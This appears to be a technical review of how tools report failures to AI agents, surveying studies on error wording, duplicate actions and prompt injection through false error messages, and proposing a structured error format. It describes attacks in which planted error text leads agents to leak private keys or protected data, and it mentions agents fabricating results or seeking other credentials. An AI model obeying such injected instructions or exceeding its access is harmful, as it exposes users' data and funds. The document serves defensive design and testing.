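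### What changes when the harness repeats the error as a user message

Woo and colleagues found that restating a failure in a new user message made several models recover more reliably. Part of the benefit may come from the authority of the user role, which would also help an attacker. Models learn to treat user messages as requests and tool results as material for carrying them out. When the harness copies an error into a user message, the model can't reliably identify the words as tool output. A false instruction that the model might have ignored in a tool result then looks like a user request.

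Nobody has tested this with Woo and colleagues' messages, but other experiments support the concern. In MCP Security Bench, attacks that impersonated the user succeeded more often on average than false errors (45.7% against 39.2%), though only for six of the ten models. The text in those attacks claimed to come from the user but was still in the tool result, whereas a copied error would actually have the user role.

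*LivePI* (2026) tested the same malicious goals through different channels. Instructions in a group chat succeeded with every model tested, while those in email succeeded in 2% to 20% of cases. The paper attributes this difference to the agent implicitly treating some channels as a source of instructions. The user's turn is such a channel by design.

Escaping the copied text offers limited protection. It replaces characters that could imitate the markers between roles, which stops the text from forging a new message, but the model can still read and obey instructions in the text. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) tested this defence in software that pastes untrusted text into a prompt. Escaping reduced successful attacks on GPT-4o mini from 68% to 54%, but on GPT-4.1 mini only from 96% to 94%. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted the attacks with and without it.

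A safer note would contain only the harness's own words, for example that the last call to `get_expenses` failed because of a temporary fault, and leave the tool's text in the tool result. The model would still see the details, but they would not carry the user's authority. The harness would have to classify the error itself, which Woo and colleagues' rules often failed to do. An attacker could also word an error to get a particular classification. A false "temporary" error could make the harness recommend repeating a payment, though this would still give the attacker much less control than writing the note.

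### Training and instructing the model to distrust errors

Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions from the system and the user over anything in a tool result. GPT-5's results only partly fit such training. It almost never obeyed a false error or an impersonated user, and it obeyed nearly half of the instructions in tool descriptions, which the benchmark placed in the system prompt. But it also obeyed 30% of the instructions hidden in retrieved files, which also reach the agent in a tool result. The benchmark can't show what caused this pattern.

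Tool results also contain useful advice, so a model that ignored every instruction in them would ignore "Call ticket_login first." Ideally, it would follow a suggested step that serves the user's request and stays within the user's permission. This is harder to judge than which source ranks higher, and none of these studies measured whether models that resist false errors also make less use of true ones.

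Instructing the model to be careful takes less effort but is less reliable. In Retinraj's older records, Qwen2.5-Coder sent the invoice to the attacker in both runs despite a warning to disregard changes suggested by an error. *NetInjectBench* (2026), which tested agents that manage computer networks, found that agents given a safety prompt still took unsafe actions in 37.8% of strong attacks. Additional reminders helped Llama 3.1 8B much more than Qwen2.5 7B. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) cites an experiment by Singh and Mittal in which the same prompt-based defence had opposite effects on different models.

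A false error message can manipulate an agent without giving it an order. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to prepare a tool call for a product offer. The prompt contained a customer's age, gender, income and occupation, along with an untrusted note that described these details as required. The models included protected details in 60 of 120 calls. Stricter privacy rules reduced the rate from 66.7% to 26.7%. Under the strictest rules, the two DeepSeek models disclosed nothing, but the three Claude models still disclosed details in 8 of 18 calls. The note wasn't an error message, but error messages often state that a field is required.

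### Scanning tool results

A scanner looks for attacks before the agent acts on them. Three of the studies tested one or more defences of this kind, mostly against attacks other than false errors:

| Study | Defence | Attacks tested | Success before and after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Classifier that looks for risky tool use | Twelve kinds, including false errors | 40.4% to 28.7% | Completed user tasks fell from 56.5% to 48.9% |
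| Li and colleagues | Injection detector on tool results | Malicious companion tools | 77.8% to 76.9% | Flagged some harmless text with special characters |
| Li and colleagues | Filter that removes unnecessary tools | Malicious companion tools | 77.8% to 67.4% | Sometimes removed the tool the task needed |
| Liu and colleagues | Content filter, with GPT-4o | Planted descriptions | 99.7% to 84.4% | Not reported |
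| Liu and colleagues | Content filter, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Planted descriptions | 98.0% to 99.8% | Not reported |

Only the classifier in the first row was tested against false errors. Zhang and colleagues report its effect as an average over all twelve attacks, so it may have done better or worse on false errors alone. For GPT-5, the classifier's harm to task completion outweighed its security benefit, according to the benchmark's combined score.

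The injection detector failed against companion tools because their results contained no instructions to detect. A malicious error helper can return a sensible explanation and still misuse the data it receives. The table's figures for companion tools cover attacks in which the malicious tool ran first. They are based on ten of the 66 real tools, so small differences mean little.

A scanner can't identify false errors just by looking for instructions, because many honest errors contain them too. Patel and Pai recommend flagging words such as "run", "send" and "delete" in error text. A rule that flagged every message with a suggested step would have flagged about 32% of the messages in Xu and Wu's survey, and almost none of those are likely to be attacks. Kosman suggests also looking at behaviour, such as an agent opening a private file immediately after an unrelated tool fails. This signal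 is more specific, but Kosman didn't test it, and some legitimate repairs also involve reading a file.

### Fixed codes and deleted steps

Another approach is to limit what an error can contain. If a tool may return only codes from a fixed list, such as "temporary" or "permission denied", an attacker can lie about what happened but can't write a new instruction. This would have protected the agent in Kosman's weather example, as long as the honest tool converted the service's reply to a code instead of forwarding it. Patel and Pai propose a less strict version that separates the code from the help text, but they didn't test it.

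Replacing error messages with bare codes removes information that helps agents recover. Small models playing text adventures won far more games when errors listed the permitted commands, which a bare code can't do. A tool could return such facts in separate fields, where the format of numbers and dates can be checked. Names and free text remain a problem, because a field for a customer's name can hold a sentence containing an attacker's instructions.

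Removing suggested steps, as Xu and Wu's filter does, keeps more of the message, but they tested the filter only on honest errors. An attacker could present an instruction as a cause, for example by saying that the call failed because the request was missing a certain file, and the filter is supposed to keep sentences like that. The filter also relies on a language model that reads the attacker's text and might follow instructions in it. Deleting genuine advice can also leave the agent stuck, as it probably would with rate limits.

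### Limiting what the agent can do after an error

A defence that checks actions still works even if the model believes the false error. In the Lisbon task, the agent needs to read expense records and post a comment. If its file access covers only the expense folder, it can't hand over a private key. Restricting the shell matters most, because an agent that falls back on it can reach nearly everything its user can.

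*NetInjectBench* compared restricting an agent's actions with giving it instructions. A fixed list of permitted tools reduced unsafe actions to 5% for both weak and strong attacks, mainly by blocking the most dangerous tool, which would also block legitimate tasks that need it. A policy gate, which allowed a high-impact action only if the request included proof of authorisation, stopped every attack in the test. None of the attacks had that proof, so the result depends on attackers being unable to obtain or forge it.

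Retinraj built a gate for recovery after a timeout. It compares each proposed action with the user's original request, including the recipient and amount, and requires the original idempotency key. It allows a retry only after the service reports that the first attempt never took effect. In the older records, this gate stopped Qwen2.5-Coder from sending the invoice to the attacker in both attacks. The newer models never attempted anything harmful, so their runs can't show whether the gate protects them.

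Retinraj examined the gate without a model by enumerating all 25,209 sequences of up to four calls in the simulation. The gate never allowed an unauthorised action. It also prevented duplicates as long as the service reported pending requests correctly, but it let some through when the service wrongly reported them as absent. A gate like this needs an exact statement of what the user wants, which is easier to give for an invoice with one recipient and one amount than for a request to fix a bug, which could justify thousands of different commands.

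Patel and Pai recommend asking the user, the usual fallback where no exact rule exists, whenever an error message contains an instruction for the agent. Following this advice literally would interrupt the user for about a third of the legitimate error messages in Xu and Wu's survey. People approve the great majority of permission prompts in Claude Code, so they would probably approve many of these extra prompts quickly. Asking only when the suggested step needs new data, a new recipient or wider access would produce fewer prompts and would still have flagged the requests for the private key in Kosman's demonstrations.

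## How should a tool report failure?

Companies and standards bodies have published plenty of advice on tool errors but almost no measurements of whether it works. The experiments on wording, placement, missing data and duplicate actions provide some of that evidence, and they support a fairly specific format for reporting a failure.

### What the published guides recommend

Designing tools for a model instead of a person goes back at least to SWE-agent, a 2024 coding agent whose creators called such a design an agent-computer interface. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* (September 2025) applies the idea to error messages. It advises developers to replace opaque codes and tracebacks (printouts of the program steps that led to a crash) with specific guidance on what to change, such as an example of correctly formatted input. A tool that cuts off a long result should also suggest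 an approach that uses fewer tokens, such as several narrow searches instead of one broad one. Most of this advice came from having Claude Code repeatedly revise Anthropic's internal tools. The revised tools did better on tasks held back for testing, but Anthropic doesn't report how much of the gain came from the error messages.

The Model Context Protocol likewise treats tool execution errors as feedback that lets a model correct itself. The specification's example error for a rejected flight date includes the current date, which the model may not know. The specification also covers tools that create something temporary, such as a shopping basket. If the basket has expired, the error should make that clear so that the model can create a new one. As Xu and Wu point out, neither Anthropic's guide nor the specification addresses who can carry out a suggested improvement.

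*Problem Details for HTTP APIs* (Nottingham, Wilde and Dalal, 2023) sets a standard for ordinary web services that separates information for programs from explanations for people. In its example, a customer with a balance of 30 tries to buy something that costs 50. The reply contains a fixed identifier for the type of problem, a short title, a `detail` string explaining this case, and extra fields with the balance and the accounts the customer could top up. Programs should read the extra fields rather than parse `detail`. A language model can easily read `detail`, so for agents this rule mainly applies to the harness.

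Google Cloud's *Self-Healing Errors* relies much more on instructions. Each failed result includes an `agent_action` field, which the agent's standing instructions tell it to follow exactly. If a patient's number is missing, for example, the instruction is to ask for the member ID and explain where to find it on the insurance card. After a second failed refund, the instruction is to transfer the customer to a billing specialist. Google Cloud calls this recovery deterministic, but only the text is fixed, and a model still has to follow it. One of the examples is also unsafe, because when a call to book an appointment times out, the agent is told to say it will try once more, without checking whether the first attempt made the booking.

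AWS's *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations* deals with the software around the model. It recommends an automatic cutoff that blocks calls to a failing tool, for example after five timeouts in a row or when half the calls in a minute fail. The cutoff tests the tool again after 30 seconds. AWS also recommends giving critical tools an ordered list of fallbacks that ends with a person, and keeping this list in a central tool registry so that developers don't have to update every agent when the tools change. Neither Google Cloud nor AWS reports an experiment.

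Some of the advice conflicts because frameworks handle exceptions differently. *Handling errors*, written for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) Python kit, says a tool should never return an error as an ordinary result, because the model would take it for the answer. *Agent error handling*, written for Google's agent kit Genkit, recommends returning a recoverable problem as an ordinary result with a field `ok` set to false. Each is right for its own kit, because an exception in a Genkit tool ends the agent's turn before the model can respond, whereas MCP passes the failure to the model. A developer who moves a tool from one kit to the other has to change how it reports failure.

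The Python guide also suggests showing the model an error only if a smarter model could have avoided it. Under that test, the model would not see an upstream timeout, which no model could have avoided, yet the guide rightly shows it one. A better test is whether the model can do anything useful once it knows about the error.

### What a program can learn from a failed result

Mehan (2026), in *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, audited how much of this information MCP servers return. A random sample of 54 repositories in the official MCP registry yielded ten reachable servers. Mehan caused 21 failures on them by calling tools that didn't exist or sending unsuitable arguments, then checked each result for six kinds of information. Mehan counted the information twice, first using only typed fields, which a program can read without interpreting language, and then using the text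 as well.

| What the result reveals | Typed fields only | Typed fields and text |
|---|---|---|
| That the call failed | 18 of 21 | 21 |
| The broad kind of response needed, such as correcting the request | 8 | 19 |
| The specific cause | 0 | 19 |
| What needs repair, such as a particular argument | 0 | 18 |
| A complete repair that requires no guessing | 0 | 0 |
| When and whether a repeat is safe | 0 | 0 |

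In the three failures that the typed fields missed, the server marked the call as a success and described the failure only in the text, which the Python guide warns against. The eight results that indicated a broad response all carried the same protocol error code. That code covers both unknown tools and bad arguments, so a program couldn't use it to determine which had occurred.

The zeros need careful interpretation because MCP has no standard fields for a tool failure's cause, how to fix it or whether the call is safe to repeat, so the typed fields could hardly have scored above zero. To avoid doing harm, Mehan also left out timeouts, rate limits and partly completed actions, where it matters most that the error message says whether a repeat is safe. One person did all the coding, and 21 failures are too few to estimate how common each problem is.

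Mehan also tested whether a cause code would help a model choose what to do. The code alone helped neither Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) nor Qwen 3.5 (under a billion). Llama made the preferred choice in 42 of 105 decisions without the code and 39 with it, while Qwen went from 6 to 5. When the message also gave the action, Llama made the preferred choice 95 times if the action was in a data field and 105 times if it was in a sentence. The corresponding figures for Qwen were 39 and 30. Those messages stated the answer, so they show only that the models could sometimes follow it.

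Typed fields can also prevent errors by describing a tool's inputs more precisely. In *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) gave a small model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, the same rules for a set of debugging tools either in prose or as a schema. The schema reduced invalid calls from an average of 5.39 per run to 3.72. Adding a structured error for each bad field left the average at 3.72. The model completed no tasks in any version, and with a schema it made more calls that were valid but useless (3.03 against 0.93). The study supports using schemas to prevent malformed calls, but the model was too weak to show whether structured errors help.

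### Seven things a failure should report

Mehan recommends separating typed controls for the harness from an explanation for models and people, as other protocols already do. The format below follows that design, but nobody has tested the whole format. In the last column, "partly" means that an experiment tested something close to the field.

| Field | What it holds | Failure it prevents | Tested? |
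|---|---|---|---|
| `cause` | Which call failed and why | Giving up on a problem the agent could fix | Yes |
| `changed` | Whether the call changed anything: yes, no or unknown | Repeating an action that took effect, or reporting it as failed | No, reasoning only |
| `repeat` | Whether the same call is safe to repeat, when, and with which key | Duplicate actions, or stopping after a temporary fault | Partly |
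| `repair_tool` | One of the server's own tools that can fix the problem | Stopping because the agent can't run a suggested command | Yes |
| `person_needed` | What a person has to do, if the agent can't continue | Endless retries, or a search for other credentials | Partly |
| `complete` | Whether any data is missing | A confident answer based on half the records | Partly |
| `deliberate` | Whether a rule caused the refusal | Removing a lock as if it were a fault | Partly |

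Knowing why a call failed helped Xu and Wu's agents repair expired logins, but it led them to give up when they hit rate limits. So when the remedy is to repeat the call, the error message also has to specify which call to repeat and when.

The value of `changed` doesn't determine the value of `repeat`. If a payment request with an idempotency key times out, the payment's status is unknown, but repeating the request with the same key is safe. If an import stops halfway, the server may have an exact record of what changed, but repeating the import could duplicate those changes. `changed` has to allow the value "unknown", since a server that lost its connection would otherwise have to guess. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes a wrapper that checks the resulting state before any retry. Such a wrapper can sometimes replace "unknown" with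 a definite answer, but not reliably while the original request is still in progress.

The evidence for `repeat` comes from related interventions. Naming the call to repeat worked for rate limits. Offering an idempotency key on every write reduced the overall duplicate rate in Li's study from 28% to 4%, but the agents learned about the keys from the tools themselves, not from an error message. Woo and colleagues think their retry guidance needs a safety flag before it is applied to tools that change things, but they didn't test one.

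The evidence is strongest for `repair_tool`. Agents recovered from expired logins far more often when the message named the login tool than when it gave a terminal command, and any agent connected to a server can call that server's tools. In *Outcome Monitors*, the notices helped because they listed recovery tools, and changing the amount of diagnostic detail made no detectable difference.

`person_needed` should be empty whenever the agent has a repair tool. Otherwise the agent may ask a person to make a repair it could make itself, as GPT-6 Astra often did. If no tool can help, an instruction to stop and tell the user usually works, though in Woo and colleagues' tests of open models its success depended heavily on where the text appeared. To provide instructions for both the agent and the user, a server could put the user's instructions in a typed field for the harness to display, and leave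 them out of the text the model reads.

The closest evidence for `complete` comes from Kaynar and colleagues, who found that agents fabricated less when a tool reported the data as unavailable than when it returned part of it. They didn't test partial data with a label. A label may not be enough when plausible data follows it, since the low-confidence warning in Chandradevan and colleagues' search experiment had almost no effect. The message should also tell the agent how to get the rest of the data.

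A server can fill in `deliberate` when it has checked a rule itself, such as a requirement for the finance role. A bare "Permission denied" from the operating system doesn't explain why the permission is missing, so the value should again be "unknown", with advice to ask before changing any permissions. Naming the broken rule reduced repeated attempts in Sankar and colleagues' experiment. Lim and Neo's rule against editing locked files also worked, but they didn't test it in an error message.

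In MCP, the typed fields can go in `structuredContent`, a result field that holds any JSON data, with the explanation in the text, but support is uneven. The Python kit leaves `structuredContent` empty when a tool raises its standard error, and Mehan notes that a proposal for a standard error object was still open in August 2026, so for now the text has to be sufficient on its own.

### Three messages rewritten

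The examples below use the invented expense and payment tools from earlier. Suppose that the agent's login has expired and the server returns "Error 401: token expired. Please run: expenses-cli login". An agent without a terminal can't follow this advice. If the server has a login tool that the agent can use, a better message is:

```text
get_expenses did not run because the login session has expired.
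It read and changed nothing.
Call sign_in, then repeat get_expenses with the same arguments.
```

If it has no such tool, only a person can help, and the last line has to change:

```text
get_expenses did not run because the login session has expired.
It read and changed nothing.
No tool on this server can renew the session. Tell the user to sign in
to the expense service again. Do not look for other credentials.
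```

Next, suppose that `create_charge` returns "Error: request timed out". The server attached an idempotency key to the first request, so it can return this:

```text
create_charge received no answer from the payment service in 30 seconds.
The service may already have charged the customer €120 for invoice 1042.
Call create_charge again with the same arguments and
idempotency_key "invoice-1042". The service charges once per key.
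If three more attempts get no answer, tell the user that the payment
is unconfirmed.
```

The typed fields hold the same facts for the harness:

```json
{ "cause": "no_answer",
  "changed": "unknown",
  "repeat": { "safe": true, "idempotency_key": "invoice-1042" },
  "repair_tool": null,
  "person_needed": null,
  "complete": null,
  "deliberate": false }
```

This message would be dangerous if the first request had gone out without the key, because the service would treat the retry as a new charge. For a payment service that doesn't accept keys, the last four lines should become:

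```text
Do not call create_charge again yet. The original request can still
go through until 15:10 UTC. After that, call list_charges for
invoice 1042, and charge again only if it shows no charge.
If you cannot wait, tell the user that the payment is unconfirmed.
```

The time must come from a limit that the payment service guarantees and must include any delay before a new charge appears in the list. Without such a limit, no check is conclusive, so the message should tell the agent to report the uncertainty and stop.

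Software that reads a carefully worded error message can also undermine it by adding misleading advice. Woo and colleagues' engine searches for certain phrases, and it treats "timed out" in an MCP result as a sign of a temporary fault. With its guidance turned on, it would add advice that retrying the same call is expected to succeed. The rewritten message happens to avoid that phrase, but tool developers can't anticipate every harness's rules. They should therefore include a typed `repeat` field that a harness can check before adding advice.

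The last example is a query that returns 500 expense records and silently leaves out another 740. The call worked, so the server should not mark it as an error, but the result should begin with a notice:

```text
INCOMPLETE: this result has 500 of the 1,240 matching records.
A total calculated from these records would be wrong.
For the correct total, call sum_expenses with the same filters.
For the other records, call get_expenses again with cursor "r501".
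```

The notice comes before the records because a harness that shortens long results might cut off a notice at the end. A tool that calculates the total is better than relying on the agent to fetch every page and add up the rows. If the missing records cannot be fetched, for instance because one of two databases is down, the evidence from Kaynar and colleagues favours returning an error with no records. The agent would then have no partial sum to report, but it would also lose 500 records that might have been enough to answer a different question.

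### How much detail is worth its tokens?

Every token a tool returns takes up space in the conversation, so Anthropic advises limiting how many it returns. Claude Code restricts tool responses to 25,000 tokens by default. In one of Anthropic's examples, the concise version of a result used 72 tokens instead of 206.

Error messages are usually short, so their length affects token use less than what the agent does next. In Xu and Wu's rate-limit trials, agents used an average of 3,098 tokens after "Wait before retrying." and 5,409 when the message named the call to repeat. The first average is lower only because most agents gave up. Dividing by the recovery rates gives roughly 50,000 tokens per recovered task with the first message and 6,100 with the second. For expired logins, the figures are about 25,000 when the message gave the terminal command and 16,200 when it named the login tool.

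A longer message adds input tokens to every later request, because the harness resends the whole conversation each time. If a message has $m$ extra tokens and the agent makes $n$ more requests, it adds $m \times n$ input tokens. Sixty extra tokens over 50 requests come to 3,000, before any discount for reused input. Each additional tool call in the rate-limit trials was associated with about 2,200 extra tokens, so the longer message would reduce total token use if it saved two calls.

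Tracebacks and complete lists of valid values can add many tokens to an error message. A tool that accepts eight expense categories can list them all in an error, but one that accepts 40,000 customer numbers should name a search tool instead.

### Useful instructions and injected ones

Google Cloud's rule that an agent must follow `agent_action` exactly is reasonable when one developer writes both the agent and its tools. But if the agent connects to somebody else's MCP server, the rule lets that server's author, or anyone whose text the server passes on, control the agent's next step. Removing all suggested steps from error messages would prevent this, but would also remove the part of the message with the best experimental support.

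A compromise is to accept a suggested step only in a restricted form. The server names one of its own tools in `repair_tool`, and the harness checks that the tool exists on that server and writes the recommendation itself. Before running the call, the harness also checks the arguments for anything the original request didn't need, such as the contents of a private file. That second check would have caught the calculator that requested an SSH key. Legitimate repairs sometimes need new information too, so the harness should ask the user about a suspicious argument rather than refuse it automatically.

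This design is based on reasoning alone, and it doesn't stop a malicious server from recommending a harmful tool of its own or putting instructions in its explanation, which the model reads. Tool authors can reduce the second risk for honest servers by keeping text from outside sources out of suggested steps. If a message has to include a customer's name or a file's contents, they should put that text in a separate field.

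### Diagnosing a fault without leaking details

An error message that helps a developer find a fault may also expose passwords, hostnames or database queries. Nottingham and colleagues warn against including stack dumps for this reason, and say the `detail` field should help the caller correct the problem rather than give debugging information. With an agent, such details may also reach the user and the company that runs the model. An agent with shell access could use a leaked database address to connect to the database directly, bypassing the tool.

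Model Context Protocol's TypeScript kit passes an exception's message to the model. The Python kit reports an unexpected failure only with a generic message, such as "Error executing tool get_author", and writes the full traceback to the server's log. Genkit also hides unexpected errors, but it passes on the text of errors that tool authors raise with Genkit's own error type, and it warns them to keep internal details out of that text.

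Hiding unexpected errors is the safer default, but it leaves the agent with little more than "Operation failed." Tool authors can avoid most of this problem by catching the failures they can foresee and writing a message for each. The message should describe the problem in terms of the tool's inputs and outputs ("the month must be in the form 2026-03"), and it can include a reference number for the full log entry, so a person can look up the details if the agent can't continue.

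A clear denial can leak information. An agent that receives the message "Reading the file on the planned Lisbon closure requires the director role" learns that a rule applies, but also that the file exists. Some services return "not found" to anyone without access. This hides the file's existence, but the agent may report that there is no such file or search for it elsewhere. A vaguer refusal, such as "This account cannot read that location", avoids both problems if the server returns it for every path in a restricted folder, whether or not the file exists.

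### Who should do what?

In Li's study, the main source of variation in duplicate actions depended on whether an immediate check could reveal if an action had taken effect. When it could, the choice of model accounted for 53% of the variation that the study could explain. When it couldn't, the tool's contract (what it accepts and guarantees) accounted for 81%. The choice of harness barely mattered in either case, although a safeguard that attached idempotency keys worked equally well in every harness tested.

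Only tool authors can report whether an action may have taken effect, which records are missing, and whether a rule blocked the call. Their tools should also accept idempotency keys for every action that would do harm if repeated, because no error message can make up for a missing key.

The harness developer has information that the server lacks, such as whether the agent has a shell or can wait, and whether a user is available to answer questions. The harness should therefore remove a terminal command from an error message before a chat assistant reads it. It should also enforce anything that mustn't depend on the model's judgement, including retry limits, permissions and the reuse of keys. When the harness blocks a call or shortens a result, it has to write the message because it caused the failure. For example, if an automatic cutoff of the kind AWS recommends stops a call, the harness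 should tell the agent that the tool never received the request, so nothing changed, and that it can try again in 30 seconds.

Training a model only on errors that have a valid correction teaches it to keep trying, so developers should also include refusals, missing data and actions whose outcome remains unknown, where the correct response is an honest report. They should also include cases like GPT-6 Astra's expired logins, where the suggested step is impossible but another tool can fix the problem. No study has measured the effect of training on such a mixture.

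### Testing a message before release

The first thing to check is what the agent receives. MCP's Python kit includes a test client that shows a tool's result as any other client would, so a developer can confirm that a failed call has the error flag set and that no internal details appear. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026), a study that included a survey of practitioners, recommends testing how errors are represented, output limits, and how the host parses returned results.

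The developer can then make the tool fail on purpose and watch what agents do. Google Cloud suggests using a hidden setting that makes a tool return a chosen error, and a test conversation with an expected reply. Its sample test passes if the agent's reply contains "member ID". Such a check can't detect a second booking or an invented result, so the test should examine the final state of every service, the list of actions that took effect, and whether the final message to the user is true.

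To compare error messages fairly, a developer can follow Xu and Wu and return each one several times from the same saved state. A useful comparison includes the old message, the new one and "Operation failed.", because a message that does worse than the bare notice needs rewriting. A test of a payment timeout needs separate cases in which the charge never happened, went through, and is still in progress. In other cases, stopping should be the right response. Otherwise, a message that tells agents to keep trying will score too high.

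Detecting rare but serious mistakes takes many runs. If a message leads to a double charge in one run out of 20, the chance of seeing at least one in $n$ independent runs is $1 - 0.95^n$. It takes 59 runs to reach a 95% chance. For a mistake that occurs once in 100 runs, it takes 299.

The test should cover agents with and without a shell, and more than one model. It should also include a version of the message with a malicious instruction in any field that can contain outside text. Developers need to repeat the test when they change models, because instructions that helped an older model can hinder a newer one. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) gives an example from Claude Code, which used to remind the model of its to-do list every five turns. Earlier models needed the reminders to stay on track, but later ones treated them as instructions to stick to the list even when they should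 have changed course.
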